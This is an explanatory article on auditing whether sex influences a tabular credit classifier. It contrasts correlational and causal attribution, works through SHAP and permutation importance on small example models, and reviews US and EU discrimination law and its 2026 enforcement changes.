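# Causal and correlational feature attribution: auditing whether a sensitive attribute drives a tabular classifier

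## Classifiers, sensitive attributes and causal graphs

Feature attribution scores how much each input of a predictive model contributes to the model's output. Auditors use it to check whether a model relies on a characteristic such as sex or race. The standard scores are correlational and require only the model and the data. Causal methods also require an assumption about which variables in the world affect which others, and that assumption can lead an auditor to the opposite conclusion about the same model.

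A tabular classifier takes one row of a table as input. In a table of credit applicants, each row is an applicant and each column is a feature, such as income, weekly working hours, postcode or marital status. The classifier uses the row x to compute a score f(x), here the probability that the applicant will repay the loan. The lender makes a yes-or-no decision by comparing the score with a threshold.

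Until recently, the leading choice for f on tabular data was gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 classification methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults, and tabular foundation models had the best average results. These are networks pretrained on large collections of mostly synthetic tables. The lender gives such a network its own labelled table along with the new applicants, and the network returns predictions without further training. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the technical report on one of these models, all of the top ten places on TabArena, a public ranking of tabular methods, now belong to tabular foundation models or to heavily tuned automatic pipelines. Neither hundreds of trees nor a pretrained network gives an auditor a short list of coefficients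 to read, so the auditor mostly has to feed in rows and observe how the scores change.

A sensitive attribute is a characteristic whose influence on decisions law or ethics restricts. For lending in the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act lists these attributes. According to a summary by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the act prohibits discrimination based on race or color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, receipt of public assistance income, and the use of consumer credit rights. The act first covered sex and marital status, and Congress added the other grounds in 1976, according to a 2026 Federal Register document. Marital status can be the sensitive attribute in one audit and an ordinary feature in another that examines the influence of sex.

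Deleting the sensitive column does not guarantee that a classifier stops using the information in it, because other columns may be proxies, meaning features that carry information about the sensitive attribute for whatever reason. Mazhar and Galhotra (2025), in *Causal Fuzzing for Verifying Machine Unlearning*, illustrate this with an invented loan model. Alice and Bob have the same income and credit score and want the same loan, but they live in different zip codes. Alice's approval probability is 0.62 and Bob's is 0.39. A regulator then forbids the use of zip code because it can be a proxy for race, and the bank removes its influence from the model. Bob's probability stays at 0.39 because the median income of his neighborhood is still an input and carries much the same information as the zip code did.

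That leaves attribution itself. Heskes, Sijben and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, start from a requirement that they think any attribution method for single predictions should meet:

f(x) = f₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Here f₀ is the model's average prediction and φᵢ is the contribution of feature i. If the average score is 0.5 and one applicant gets 0.8, the contributions must add up to 0.3. The equation fixes only the total, and there are several defensible ways to divide it among the features. SHAP, which Baesens and colleagues describe as popular in the credit industry, is the best-known family of methods for doing this. Permutation importance, the other standard score, measures how much the model's error rises when one feature's column is shuffled, and does not divide up a prediction.

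### The running example

A very small case is enough to show where the methods part ways. It has two features. Sex, S, is 0 or 1, and each value makes up half of the file. Long working hours, H, is 1 for people who work long hours and 0 for everyone else. Of the people with S = 1, 70% work long hours; of the people with S = 0, 30% do. Three classifiers score the same people:

- A = 0.2 + 0.6H
- B = 0.2 + 0.1S + 0.5H
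- C = 0.4 − 0.2S + 0.5H

Real classifiers are much more complex, but formulas this short let the reader check every later result by hand. The file contains only four kinds of people.

| S | H | Share of the file | Score A | Score B | Score C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 35% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 15% | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 15% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 35% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

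The simplest thing an auditor can compute from this table is the group gap, the difference between the two groups in average score (or in the rate of favorable decisions). In symbols, it is E[f | S = 1] − E[f | S = 0], where E means "average" and the bar means "among those with".

For classifier A, people with S = 1 average 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.62 and people with S = 0 average 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.38, a gap of 0.24. For B, the averages are 0.65 and 0.35, a gap of 0.30. For C, both averages are 0.55, so the gap is 0.

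A has a gap even though S does not appear in its formula, because the groups differ by 0.4 in their share of long hours and A adds 0.6 for long hours, and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) apply the same arithmetic to a famous real case, graduate admissions at Berkeley, where men's admission rate was 14 percentage points above women's. They show that a model in which the admission decision does not use gender fits this figure. In their model, men are 0.2 more likely to apply to a science department, and applying there adds 0.7 to the chance of admission, so the gap is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. A group gap on its own is therefore poor evidence that a decision rule uses sex.

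C's zero is not evidence of the opposite either. C subtracts 0.2 for everyone with S = 1, but the group's longer hours happen to add 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the two cancel in the average.

### Causal graphs, mediators and confounders

None of this arithmetic depends on why hours differ between the sexes. To state a reason precisely, analysts draw a causal graph, a diagram with no loops whose arrows show which variables directly affect which. For example, S → H means that sex directly affects hours. Authors interpret arrows slightly differently. Hernán and Robins (2024), in their textbook *Causal Inference*, read an arrow as a claim that the direct effect exists for at least one person, whereas Plečko and Bareinboim read it as allowing for an effect that may turn out to be zero. They agree that a missing arrow rules out the direct effect for everybody, so most of an analyst's assumptions lie in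 the arrows left out.

A mediator is a variable through which the attribute affects the output, such as H in S → H → Y, where S is the attribute and Y is the classifier's score. In Hernán and Robins's example, aspirin lowers the risk of heart disease by making blood platelets less likely to clump, so platelet clumping is the mediator. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (2026) defines a mediator for classifiers similarly, as a variable that the attribute directly influences and that directly affects the prediction, passing on part of the attribute's effect.

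A confounder is a variable that is correlated with the attribute without being an effect of it, and that also affects the output Y. Causal graphs usually show this with a dashed two-headed arrow between the attribute and the confounder, and an ordinary arrow from the confounder to Y. In the textbook example, people who carry cigarette lighters have higher rates of lung cancer because smoking leads people to carry lighters and also causes the disease, not because lighters are harmful.

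Sorting columns into confounders and mediators is a large part of the work in a causal audit. Plečko and Bareinboim built a template for it, the standard fairness model, which consists of an attribute, a group of confounders, a group of mediators and an outcome. They apply it to COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending for courts in Broward County, Florida. Race is the attribute, age and gender are confounders, and juvenile offenses, prior offenses and the degree of the charge are mediators. The analyst has to decide which group each column belongs to, but avoids a good deal of argument by not having to work out how the variables within a group affect one another.

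In the running example only one column needs sorting, and there are two ways to do it.

In the **effect graph**, sex affects hours (S → H) and hours affect the score, so hours are a mediator. Perhaps employers offer long shifts to one sex more readily, or the other does most of the childcare.

In the **recruitment graph**, S ← R → H, sex has no effect on hours, but both depend on R, the channel through which a person came into the file. Suppose half of the rows come from a channel where 90% of people have S = 1 and 75% work long hours, the other half come from a channel where the figures are 10% and 25%, and sex and hours are unrelated within each channel. The share working long hours is then 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70 among people with S = 1, and 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.30 among people with S = 0. These are the same figures as in the example, but hours are now a confounder.

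An arrow from recruitment into sex means that the recruitment channel comes first and makes one value of S more likely than the other in a given row, not that recruiters change anyone's sex. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, draw the same concern differently. They treat birth sex as close to random in the general population and inclusion in the dataset as a common effect of sex and other features. Two causes of one effect generally become associated when an analyst looks only at cases where the effect occurred. Their examples include Adult, a census extract much used in fairness research, which contains only people with positive working hours and yearly earnings above 100 dollars. In either graph, sex and hours can be associated in the data without sex having changed anybody's hours.

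### Interventions and potential outcomes

The two graphs imply the same patterns in the file's data, but they imply different results if sex were different. Expressing that hypothetical change requires its own notation.

The do-operator distinguishes setting a variable from observing it. P(H = 1 | S = 1) is the share of long hours among people who have S = 1. P(H = 1 | do(S = 1)) is the share there would be if an outside intervention gave everyone S = 1. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) represents each variable with an equation and sets a variable by replacing its equation with the chosen constant, leaving the other equations unchanged. In the effect graph, the equation for hours contains S, so setting S = 1 for everyone raises the share of long hours to 0.7. In the recruitment graph, the equation for hours contains only R, so setting S doesn't affect hours and the share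 stays at the file's overall average of 0.5.

| | Effect graph | Recruitment graph |
|---|---|---|
| P(H = 1 given S = 1) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| P(H = 1 given do(S = 1)) | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Potential outcomes apply the same idea to one person. H(1) is the value a person's hours would take if S were set to 1, and H(0) is the value if S were set to 0. One mechanism that fits the effect graph gives each person a random number U, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and assigns long hours when U is below 0.3 + 0.4S. Three in ten people then work long hours whatever their sex, another three in ten never do, and the remaining four in ten work long hours only if S = 1, so they have H(0) = 0 and H(1) = 1. In the recruitment graph, H(0) = H(1) for every person.

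Nobody can check these figures for an individual, because we observe only the potential outcome for that person's actual sex. Wang and colleagues call this a missing data problem, since at least one of the two values is always missing. An auditor of a classifier is somewhat better placed than a medical researcher, because the potential outcome of the score is Y(s) = f(s, H(s)) and the auditor can run f on any pair of values. But the auditor doesn't know H(s), the values the person's other features would have had if their sex had been s.

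More rows would not help to choose between the graphs. As long as the file does not record the recruitment channel, both graphs produce exactly the four shares in the table, and a file of ten million people would only estimate the same shares with less noise. Heskes and colleagues illustrate this with four causal structures over two features, all with the same data distribution, and a model that ignores one of the features, as A ignores sex. Wang and colleagues note that extra assumptions about the form of the relationships can sometimes distinguish such graphs. Without such assumptions, the information has to come from outside the table, for instance from whoever did the recruiting.

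Whether sex affects A's scores depends on the causal graph. A causal analysis still applies when the protected feature is only an ancestor of the outcome, meaning that it affects the outcome only through other variables (*Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, 2026). In the effect graph, sex is an ancestor of A's score through hours. In the recruitment graph, no chain of arrows leads from sex to that score, and the gap of 0.24 comes entirely from who is in the file. The auditor has to find out which of these explains the gap. C's gap is zero, which raises no suspicion, but the auditor still has to explain it, because two people who both work long hours get scores of 0.9 and 0.7 when the only recorded difference between them is their sex.

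## Deciding which kind of influence the audit must measure

The question "Does sex drive this classifier?" is too vague to answer by computation. It could refer to the difference in scores between the sexes, the model's response to its sex input, or the score a person would have received had their sex been different. Classifiers A and C each pass on some of these measures and fail on others, so an auditor has to choose what to measure before running any tests.

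### Association, input influence and attribute influence

Association is the group gap, and computing it takes only the scores and a column recording sex. In *The Fairness Field Guide*, Carey and Wu (2022) call the absence of any association independence. For yes-or-no decisions, this means P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1), where Ŷ = 1 is a favorable decision. They also repeat Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's criticism that a lender can equalize approval rates by choosing carefully among the applicants in one group and at random in the other.

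Input influence is the change in the output when the auditor changes one entry in a row and keeps the others fixed. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu et al., 2024) averages this change over all the rows. For sex in the running example, that is the average of f(1, h) − f(0, h), where h is the person's recorded hours. For A, both terms equal 0.2 + 0.6h, so the average is 0. For C, the difference is −0.2 in every row. The auditor must be able to run the model but needs no theory about why people work the hours they do.

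Attribute influence is how much the output would change if a person's sex were different and the features affected by sex changed accordingly. In potential-outcome notation, it is f(1, H(1)) − f(0, H(0)), where H denotes those features and its two values must come from the causal graph.

| Average change or difference, S = 1 against S = 0 | A | C |
|---|---|---|
| Association (group gap) | 0.24 | 0 |
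| Input influence | 0 | −0.2 |
| Attribute influence, effect graph | 0.24 | 0 |
| Attribute influence, recruitment graph | 0 | −0.2 |

The bottom two rows repeat the top two only because the example is small. The effect graph has no confounder, so the whole gap is an effect of sex. The recruitment graph has no mediator, so sex can affect the score only through the model's sex input. Real datasets usually contain both confounders and mediators, so all three quantities can differ.

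C's zero in the effect graph is also an average over people whose scores move in opposite directions. Under the mechanism described earlier, four in ten people work long hours only if S = 1. Changing S from 0 to 1 raises their score by 0.3, from 0.4 to 0.7. The other six in ten work the same hours either way, and their score falls by 0.2. The average change is 0.4 × 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0, even though everyone's score changes.

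The auditor also has to decide whether to examine scores or decisions, because an audit of C's scores alone would miss the effects of the lender's approval threshold. Suppose the lender approves anyone whom C scores at 0.5 or more. Everyone who works long hours gets a loan, so the approval rate is 70% for S = 1 and 30% for S = 0, even though the average scores are equal. Overwriting the sex entry changes no decisions. If the lender raises the threshold to 0.8, only people with S = 0 and long hours qualify. The approval rate is then 30% for S = 0 and zero for S = 1, and the outcome for everyone who works long hours depends on the sex entry.

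### What "causal" refers to

The distinction practitioners often draw between causal and correlational attribution methods is too coarse, because it doesn't specify what the cause is supposed to affect. Overwriting a column and rerunning the model is an experiment, but it tests only the computer program.

The difference between setting a variable and observing it applies to a model's inputs too. Tschantz (2022) notes in *What is Proxy Discrimination?* that the two give the same result when the auditor fixes every input, because no other input is left to vary. When the auditor fixes only some inputs, the results can differ. For example, people with S = 1 average 0.62 under A, but setting everyone's sex column to 1 leaves the average at 0.5.

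The two main versions of SHAP differ in whether they measure causal or correlational influence. Marginal SHAP fills in unknown features from their overall distribution, regardless of the known features' values. It therefore gives sex no credit in A, whose output does not depend on sex. Marginal SHAP measures the causal effect of the model's inputs on its output, not causal effects in the world, so its values are the same in the effect graph and the recruitment graph. Conditional SHAP fills in hours from their distribution given the person's sex. Learning that S = 1 then raises the expected score of A from 0.5 to 0.62, so sex gets credit even though A does not use it. That credit is correlational, and it is also the same in both graphs. Specialists disagree about which distribution SHAP should use, but neither choice measures attribute influence.

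Cheng and colleagues use the words differently and call input influence "inherently association". They are interested in the real outcome, here repayment, rather than the score. A model trained on monthly figures may predict more drownings when someone raises its ice-cream input, although ice cream does not cause drowning. They prove that a feature with nonzero average input influence is a direct cause of the outcome under strict conditions: the data reflect the causal graph faithfully, the model has learned the conditional probabilities exactly, the file includes all the direct causes, and no feature is itself an effect of the outcome. When a direct cause is missing from the file, a feature that stands in for it can have influence too. So C's −0.2 establishes that the sex entry changes the score, but not whether sex affects repayment, which an audit of the classifier does not have to settle.

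### The legal categories

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice burdens one group more than another without sufficient justification. *Fair Enough?* (Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2023) describes the European division into direct and indirect discrimination as similar. Its example of direct discrimination is a credit model that has learned to give a bonus or penalty for gender itself. If the model ignores gender but uses income, which differs between men and women, any discrimination is indirect.

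Input influence is the natural measure for disparate treatment. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main American statute on employment discrimination, forbids employers to act against someone "because of" sex. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court interpreted those words as a but-for test. Under this test, Justice Gorsuch wrote for the majority, courts "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". Sex does not have to be the only cause, or even the main one. A passes this test at any threshold. With the threshold at 0.8, C fails it for every person with S = 1 and long hours, since changing the sex entry to 0 turns their refusal into an approval.

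A disparate impact claim starts from association. Under Title VII, the complaining party first shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the complaining party can still win by pointing to an equally effective, less harmful alternative. Parsons Behle's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of a requirement to lift 100 pounds, which excludes more women than men and is lawful only if the job demands it. The four-fifths rule, a common rule of thumb for the first step, treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer used A with a threshold of 0.5, the rates would be 30% and 70%, a ratio of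 0.43.

European law includes the justification in the definition of indirect discrimination. Under Directive 2006/54/EC, which covers sex discrimination in employment, a neutral criterion that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless a legitimate aim justifies it and the means are "appropriate and necessary". The UK Equality Act 2010 has a similar test of proportionate means. A separate 2004 EU directive covers gender in the supply of goods and services.

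Plečko and Bareinboim translate these categories into causal effects, associating disparate treatment with the direct effect of the attribute and disparate impact with the indirect and spurious effects. The analyst can exempt variables that qualify as business necessities. This translation is useful for organizing an audit, though the categories and effects match only roughly.

### Enforcement in late 2026

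US federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate impact. In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the change, traces it to an April 2025 executive order. The order told agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulation and enforcement.

In credit, the standard had been part of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, since 1977. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed this "effects test" and declared that there is no disparate-impact liability under the act, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The rule took effect on July 21. By then, the bureau had stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant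 Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission followed on August 7. It will no longer bring disparate-impact claims but will continue to pursue disparate treatment under the act, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement*.

Opponents are challenging the credit rule in court. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued in Washington in May 2026. They argue that the statute's phrase "on the basis of" already covers effects, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026). The bureau says the statute lacks the effects-based language found in other laws. In October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over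 Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

The rule also has limited reach. According to LexBlog's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), disparate impact liability still applies to mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and state laws are unaffected. Lenders will notice the difference in credit cards, personal loans and most car loans.

Employment differs because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, two decades after the Supreme Court created the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. Agencies can decline to enforce the provision but cannot repeal it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) announced in September 2025 that it would end investigations based solely on disparate impact, according to a letter from Representative Scott to its chair. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that Title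 VII's disparate-impact provisions are unconstitutional as the commission interprets and applies them. An employment lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* stresses that the opinion does not change the statute, and employees can still sue.

The commission is also preparing to withdraw its Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule. It has sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Ogletree Deakins reports that the official agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027.

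Indirect discrimination remains unlawful in the European Union, and the AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Providers of these systems must examine training data for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Regoli and colleagues note that under the act, developers may process special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This helps because nobody can compute a gap between groups without knowing who belongs to each one. Under the 2024 text, most high-risk duties were to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit and hiring, so an auditor should check which date applies to the system.

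Federal regulators are interested in disparate treatment by American lenders that offer unsecured loans, so measuring input influence is more urgent for these lenders. A mortgage lender, an employer or a European bank still needs to measure the group gap and explain what produces it.

### Where effects and doctrines do not match

The result of the but-for test in *Bostock* depends on what is held fixed, which in a table depends on how the columns are coded. If a rule rejects anyone in a same-sex relationship, and the file records the applicant's sex and the partner's sex, overwriting the applicant's sex changes the decision. If the file instead records the applicant's sex and whether the relationship is same-sex, overwriting sex changes nothing, even though the people and the original decisions are the same. The majority in *Bostock* compared a man attracted to men with a woman attracted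 to men, which corresponds to the first way of coding. Justice Alito's dissent added a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also dismiss. An auditor who finds no input influence should therefore check whether another column is defined in terms of sex.

Using a model can also be direct sex discrimination even if the model has no sex input. In *Dekker* (1990), the European Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant discriminates directly on grounds of sex. In a classifier with a pregnancy column but no sex column, sex would have zero input influence.

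Intention causes a related difficulty. An employer who adopts a criterion to exclude women engages in disparate treatment, even if the criterion never mentions sex. Tschantz distinguishes four properties that people conflate when they call a feature a proxy: whether it is associated with the sensitive attribute, whether the model uses it, whether the resulting decisions differ between groups, and whether the model uses it *because* of the association. The first three hold for hours in classifier A. The fourth depends on how A was built, so the auditor can't determine it by running A. The auditor would need to examine the training records, or retrain the model with the sex column restored and see whether it still relied on hours.

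Regoli and colleagues describe a real case of this kind. Journalists found that Amazon's same-day delivery skipped mostly Black neighborhoods in several US cities. In Boston, the service left out Roxbury, where 59% of residents were Black, while covering every area around it. Amazon said demographics had played no part, but the delivery map alone could not show whether that was true.

The biggest mismatch is with disparate impact, where the cause at issue is the employer's or lender's practice and sex only defines the groups being compared. If a company using A stops adding 0.6 for long hours, the gap of 0.24 disappears in both the effect graph and the recruitment graph. The practice therefore produces the gap in both, although sex has no influence on A's score in the recruitment graph. A company could not defend itself simply by showing that sex did not cause anyone's hours, though it might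 argue that an odd recruitment channel makes the file a poor basis for comparing the groups. According to Ogletree Deakins, the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion would make these claims harder to win by requiring plaintiffs to prove that a specific practice caused the disparity, instead of pointing to an unbalanced workforce or outside social conditions. This requirement still concerns the effect of a practice rather than the effect of sex.

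Business necessity is also hard to translate into a measure. An analyst can mark hours as an exempt variable, but courts examine whether a particular use of hours is necessary for a particular purpose. Regoli and colleagues observe that if improving accuracy is enough to justify using a feature, hardly any indirect discrimination remains, since a trained model mostly keeps features that help it predict. They cite surveys by Albach and Wright of 2,157 online workers, who mostly judged a feature fair to use if it made predictions more accurate. The Office of Legal Counsel moves partway toward this standard by treating aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores as presumptively job-related. Deciding whether a less harmful alternative exists requires comparing the model with others, which no measure computed on a single model can do.

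Finally, reducing one kind of discrimination can create the other. C looks like a repaired version of a model that rewarded long hours, but its average scores for men and women match only because it uses sex as an input. The Supreme Court addressed this conflict in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), after New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam on which white candidates had done better. The Court held that such race-based action requires strong evidence that the city would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact.

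### Whether sex or race can be a cause

Attribute influence has a more basic problem. It presupposes that "had this person's sex been different" describes something definite.

The statistician Paul Holland thought that an attribute such as sex can be associated with an outcome but cannot cause it. His paper *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986) popularized the motto "no causation without manipulation". Holland compared three explanations of a student's exam result: she did well because she is a woman, because she studied, and because her teacher coached her. Coaching is a treatment, since the same student could have gone without it, whereas being a woman is an attribute. In the running example, H(0) and H(1) are well defined for a person whom an employer might or might not have offered a long shift. Their meaning is much less clear when the person's sex is supposed to vary. A different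 sex from conception would have meant a different upbringing, and probably a different education and job, whereas a change last week might have left working hours the same.

In *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) raise an objection that would hold even if sex were easy to manipulate. An analyst who draws a causal graph treats sex as a trait that exists apart from its effects, and assumes that one arrow can be altered without changing what the others mean. They argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. Suppose S = 0 stands for women, who work shorter hours (H) because others expect them to look after the children. If that expectation is part of what it is to be a woman in that society, shorter hours are no more an effect of being a woman than being unmarried is an effect of being a bachelor. The arrow from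 S to H would then be a mistake, however well it fit the data.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion through the philosophy of counterfactuals. We can't evaluate a counterfactual such as "had she been a man" without knowing what else would have been different, and that depends on a theory of what the social category consists of. They think that social categories often don't permit the manipulation that such counterfactuals require, and that some fairness methods rely on an incoherent account of those categories.

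Judea Pearl, who developed the do-operator, holds instead that a variable can be a cause even if no one can manipulate it, provided that other variables respond to it. This is a better reply to Holland than to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who doubt that sex and hours are separate enough for one to respond to the other.

Another reply is to study perceived sex or race. In *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, Greiner and Rubin (2011) place the treatment at the moment a decision maker first perceives the characteristic, and treat everything the person did before then as background. Experimenters can vary perceptions. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent employers fictitious résumés with randomly assigned names, and those with typically white names received about 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names.

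For a classifier with a sex column, perceived sex is the entry in that column. A person's hours are already fixed when the model receives the row, so the effect of perceived sex is the input influence, which is 0 for A and −0.2 for C. The reply gives the second figure a well-defined meaning but does not help defend the claim that sex accounts for A's gap of 0.24.

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, propose dividing the attribute into components. For race, these include skin color, name, dialect, neighborhood and social status, and researchers can vary some of these or find situations in which they vary. The same approach works for sex in the effect graph. Suppose an audit established that employers' shift offers alone explain the difference in hours. If people with S = 0 received the same offers as everyone else, their share of long hours would rise from 30% to 70% and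 their average score under A from 0.38 to 0.62. The increase is again 0.24, but it is now the effect of something employers do and could stop doing. The drawback is that the auditor has to specify a component, and a finding about shift offers does not carry over to childcare or schooling. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's worry also partly remains, because unequal shift offers are sex discrimination only through their connection with sex.

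This objection doesn't apply to input influence, because the table records sex as a number, and anyone with access to the model can change a 1 to a 0 and rerun it. The objection still applies to attribute influence, so an auditor who reports attribute influence should state what change in the world the figure describes.

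## Running SHAP and permutation importance, and what they show

To measure input influence, auditors usually start with SHAP or permutation importance, since both have free software. The choice between the two can greatly change what an auditor concludes about the same classifier, and so can the choice between the marginal and conditional versions of SHAP.

### Dividing a score among the features

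SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Here the members are the features, and the earnings are the difference between one person's score and the average score. Let v(T) be the expected score when the auditor knows only the features in a set T. With n features in total, the contribution of feature i is

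φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

The sum covers every set T that does not contain i, and |T| is the number of features in T. The second bracket is the change in the expected score when the auditor learns feature i after learning the features in T. The first is a weight. If the auditor learns the features in random order, it is the probability that exactly the features in T come before i. Two features have only two possible orders, so the contribution of sex in the running example is an average of two changes:

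φ(sex) = ½ × [v(sex) − v(∅)] + ½ × [v(sex, hours) − v(hours)]

Here v(∅) is the average score, which is the auditor's best guess before learning anything.

Shapley proved that no other rule meets all four of these conditions: the shares add up to the total, a member who never changes v gets nothing, two members who always change v equally get equal shares, and when two games are added together, each member's shares from them add too. Computing the shares can be slow because the number of sets doubles with every extra feature and passes a million at 20 features, so software either samples the sets or uses shortcuts that depend on the type of model.

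The formula doesn't say how to compute v. A classifier needs a value in every column, so the auditor has to fill in the unknown features, and the two versions of SHAP do this differently. With x_T for the person's known values and X_rest for the unknown features, marginal SHAP uses

v(T) = E[ f(x_T, X_rest) ]

and conditional SHAP uses

v(T) = E[ f(X) | X_T = x_T ]

Classifier B's score is 0.2 + 0.1S + 0.5H. A person with S = 1 and H = 1 scores 0.8, and the average score is 0.5, so SHAP divides the 0.3 difference among the features.

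For the marginal version, the auditor sets S = 1 in every row and leaves hours unchanged. Half of the people in the file work long hours, so v(sex) = 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55. Setting H = 1 in every row instead gives v(hours) = 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.75. The attribution to sex is therefore ½ × (0.55 − 0.50) + ½ × (0.80 − 0.75) = 0.05.

For the conditional version, the auditor averages only over matching rows. Among people with S = 1, 70% work long hours, so v(sex) = 0.65. Among people who work long hours, 70% have S = 1, so v(hours) = 0.77. The attribution to sex is ½ × (0.65 − 0.50) + ½ × (0.80 − 0.77) = 0.09.

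The same steps give the values for the other two classifiers.

| Person with S = 1, H = 1 | Sex, marginal | Hours, marginal | Sex, conditional | Hours, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0.2 + 0.6H | 0 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| B = 0.2 + 0.1S + 0.5H | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| C = 0.4 − 0.2S + 0.5H | −0.10 | 0.25 | −0.03 | 0.18 |

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives a shortcut for linear models, in which a feature's marginal SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between the person's value and the feature's average. For sex in C, a person with S = 1 gets −0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = −0.10. The result depends on who else is in the file. If 90% of the rows had S = 1, people with S = 1 would get only −0.02 and people with S = 0 would get +0.18. A penalty that falls on nearly everyone looks small because SHAP compares each person with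 the average, not with someone of the other sex. The signed values also average to zero over the whole file, so an auditor who wants one figure per feature has to average the absolute values.

The conditional values have a formula too. For two features rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives

φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

where the βs are the coefficients and ρ is the correlation between the features. The first term is the marginal value, and the second moves credit between correlated features. In the running example ρ is 0.4, and after rescaling, the person's two values are both 1 and A's weight on hours is 0.3. A's weight on sex is 0, so sex gets 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, all of it moved over from hours. In C, the same transfer shrinks the value for sex from −0.10 to −0.03 and hides most of the penalty.

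### Which version the software computes

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee defined SHAP with conditional filling in the 2017 paper that introduced it. Their general-purpose program, Kernel SHAP, approximates this by treating the features as independent. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) points out that this amounts to marginal filling. An auditor can therefore report marginal numbers next to the conditional formula without anyone noticing.

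The latest release listed in SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) is version 0.52.0, from May 28, 2026. The quantity SHAP computes depends on the "explainer", the routine for a given kind of model, and on its settings.

| Explainer and setting | How it fills in unknown features |
|---|---|
| Kernel | Marginally |
| Tree, with a background dataset | Marginally |
| Tree, without a background dataset | From training counts along the tree's branches |
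| Linear, with the Independent or Partition masker | Marginally |
| Linear, with the Impute masker | Conditionally |

In SHAP, a masker replaces unknown values. The Impute masker estimates them from the known ones, according to SHAP's reference page. The software calls marginal filling "interventional", which refers to interventions on the model's inputs.

The tree explainer needs the most care because gradient boosting is so common on tabular data. Its default setting is "auto", which according to SHAP's documentation uses marginal filling if the auditor supplies background data and branch counts otherwise. Branch counting matches neither definition, and its results can depend on the order of the splits. Suppose B is a decision tree that splits first on hours and then on sex. Given only sex, the explainer follows both branches of the hours split with equal weight and gets v(sex) = 0.55.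 Given only hours, it weights the two sexes by their shares among people with those hours and gets 0.77. Sex then receives 0.04. If the tree splits on sex first, the two figures are 0.65 and 0.75, and sex receives 0.10, even though both trees give every applicant the same score. An auditor can avoid this dependence on split order by passing in background data, for which the documentation suggests 100 to 1,000 random rows.

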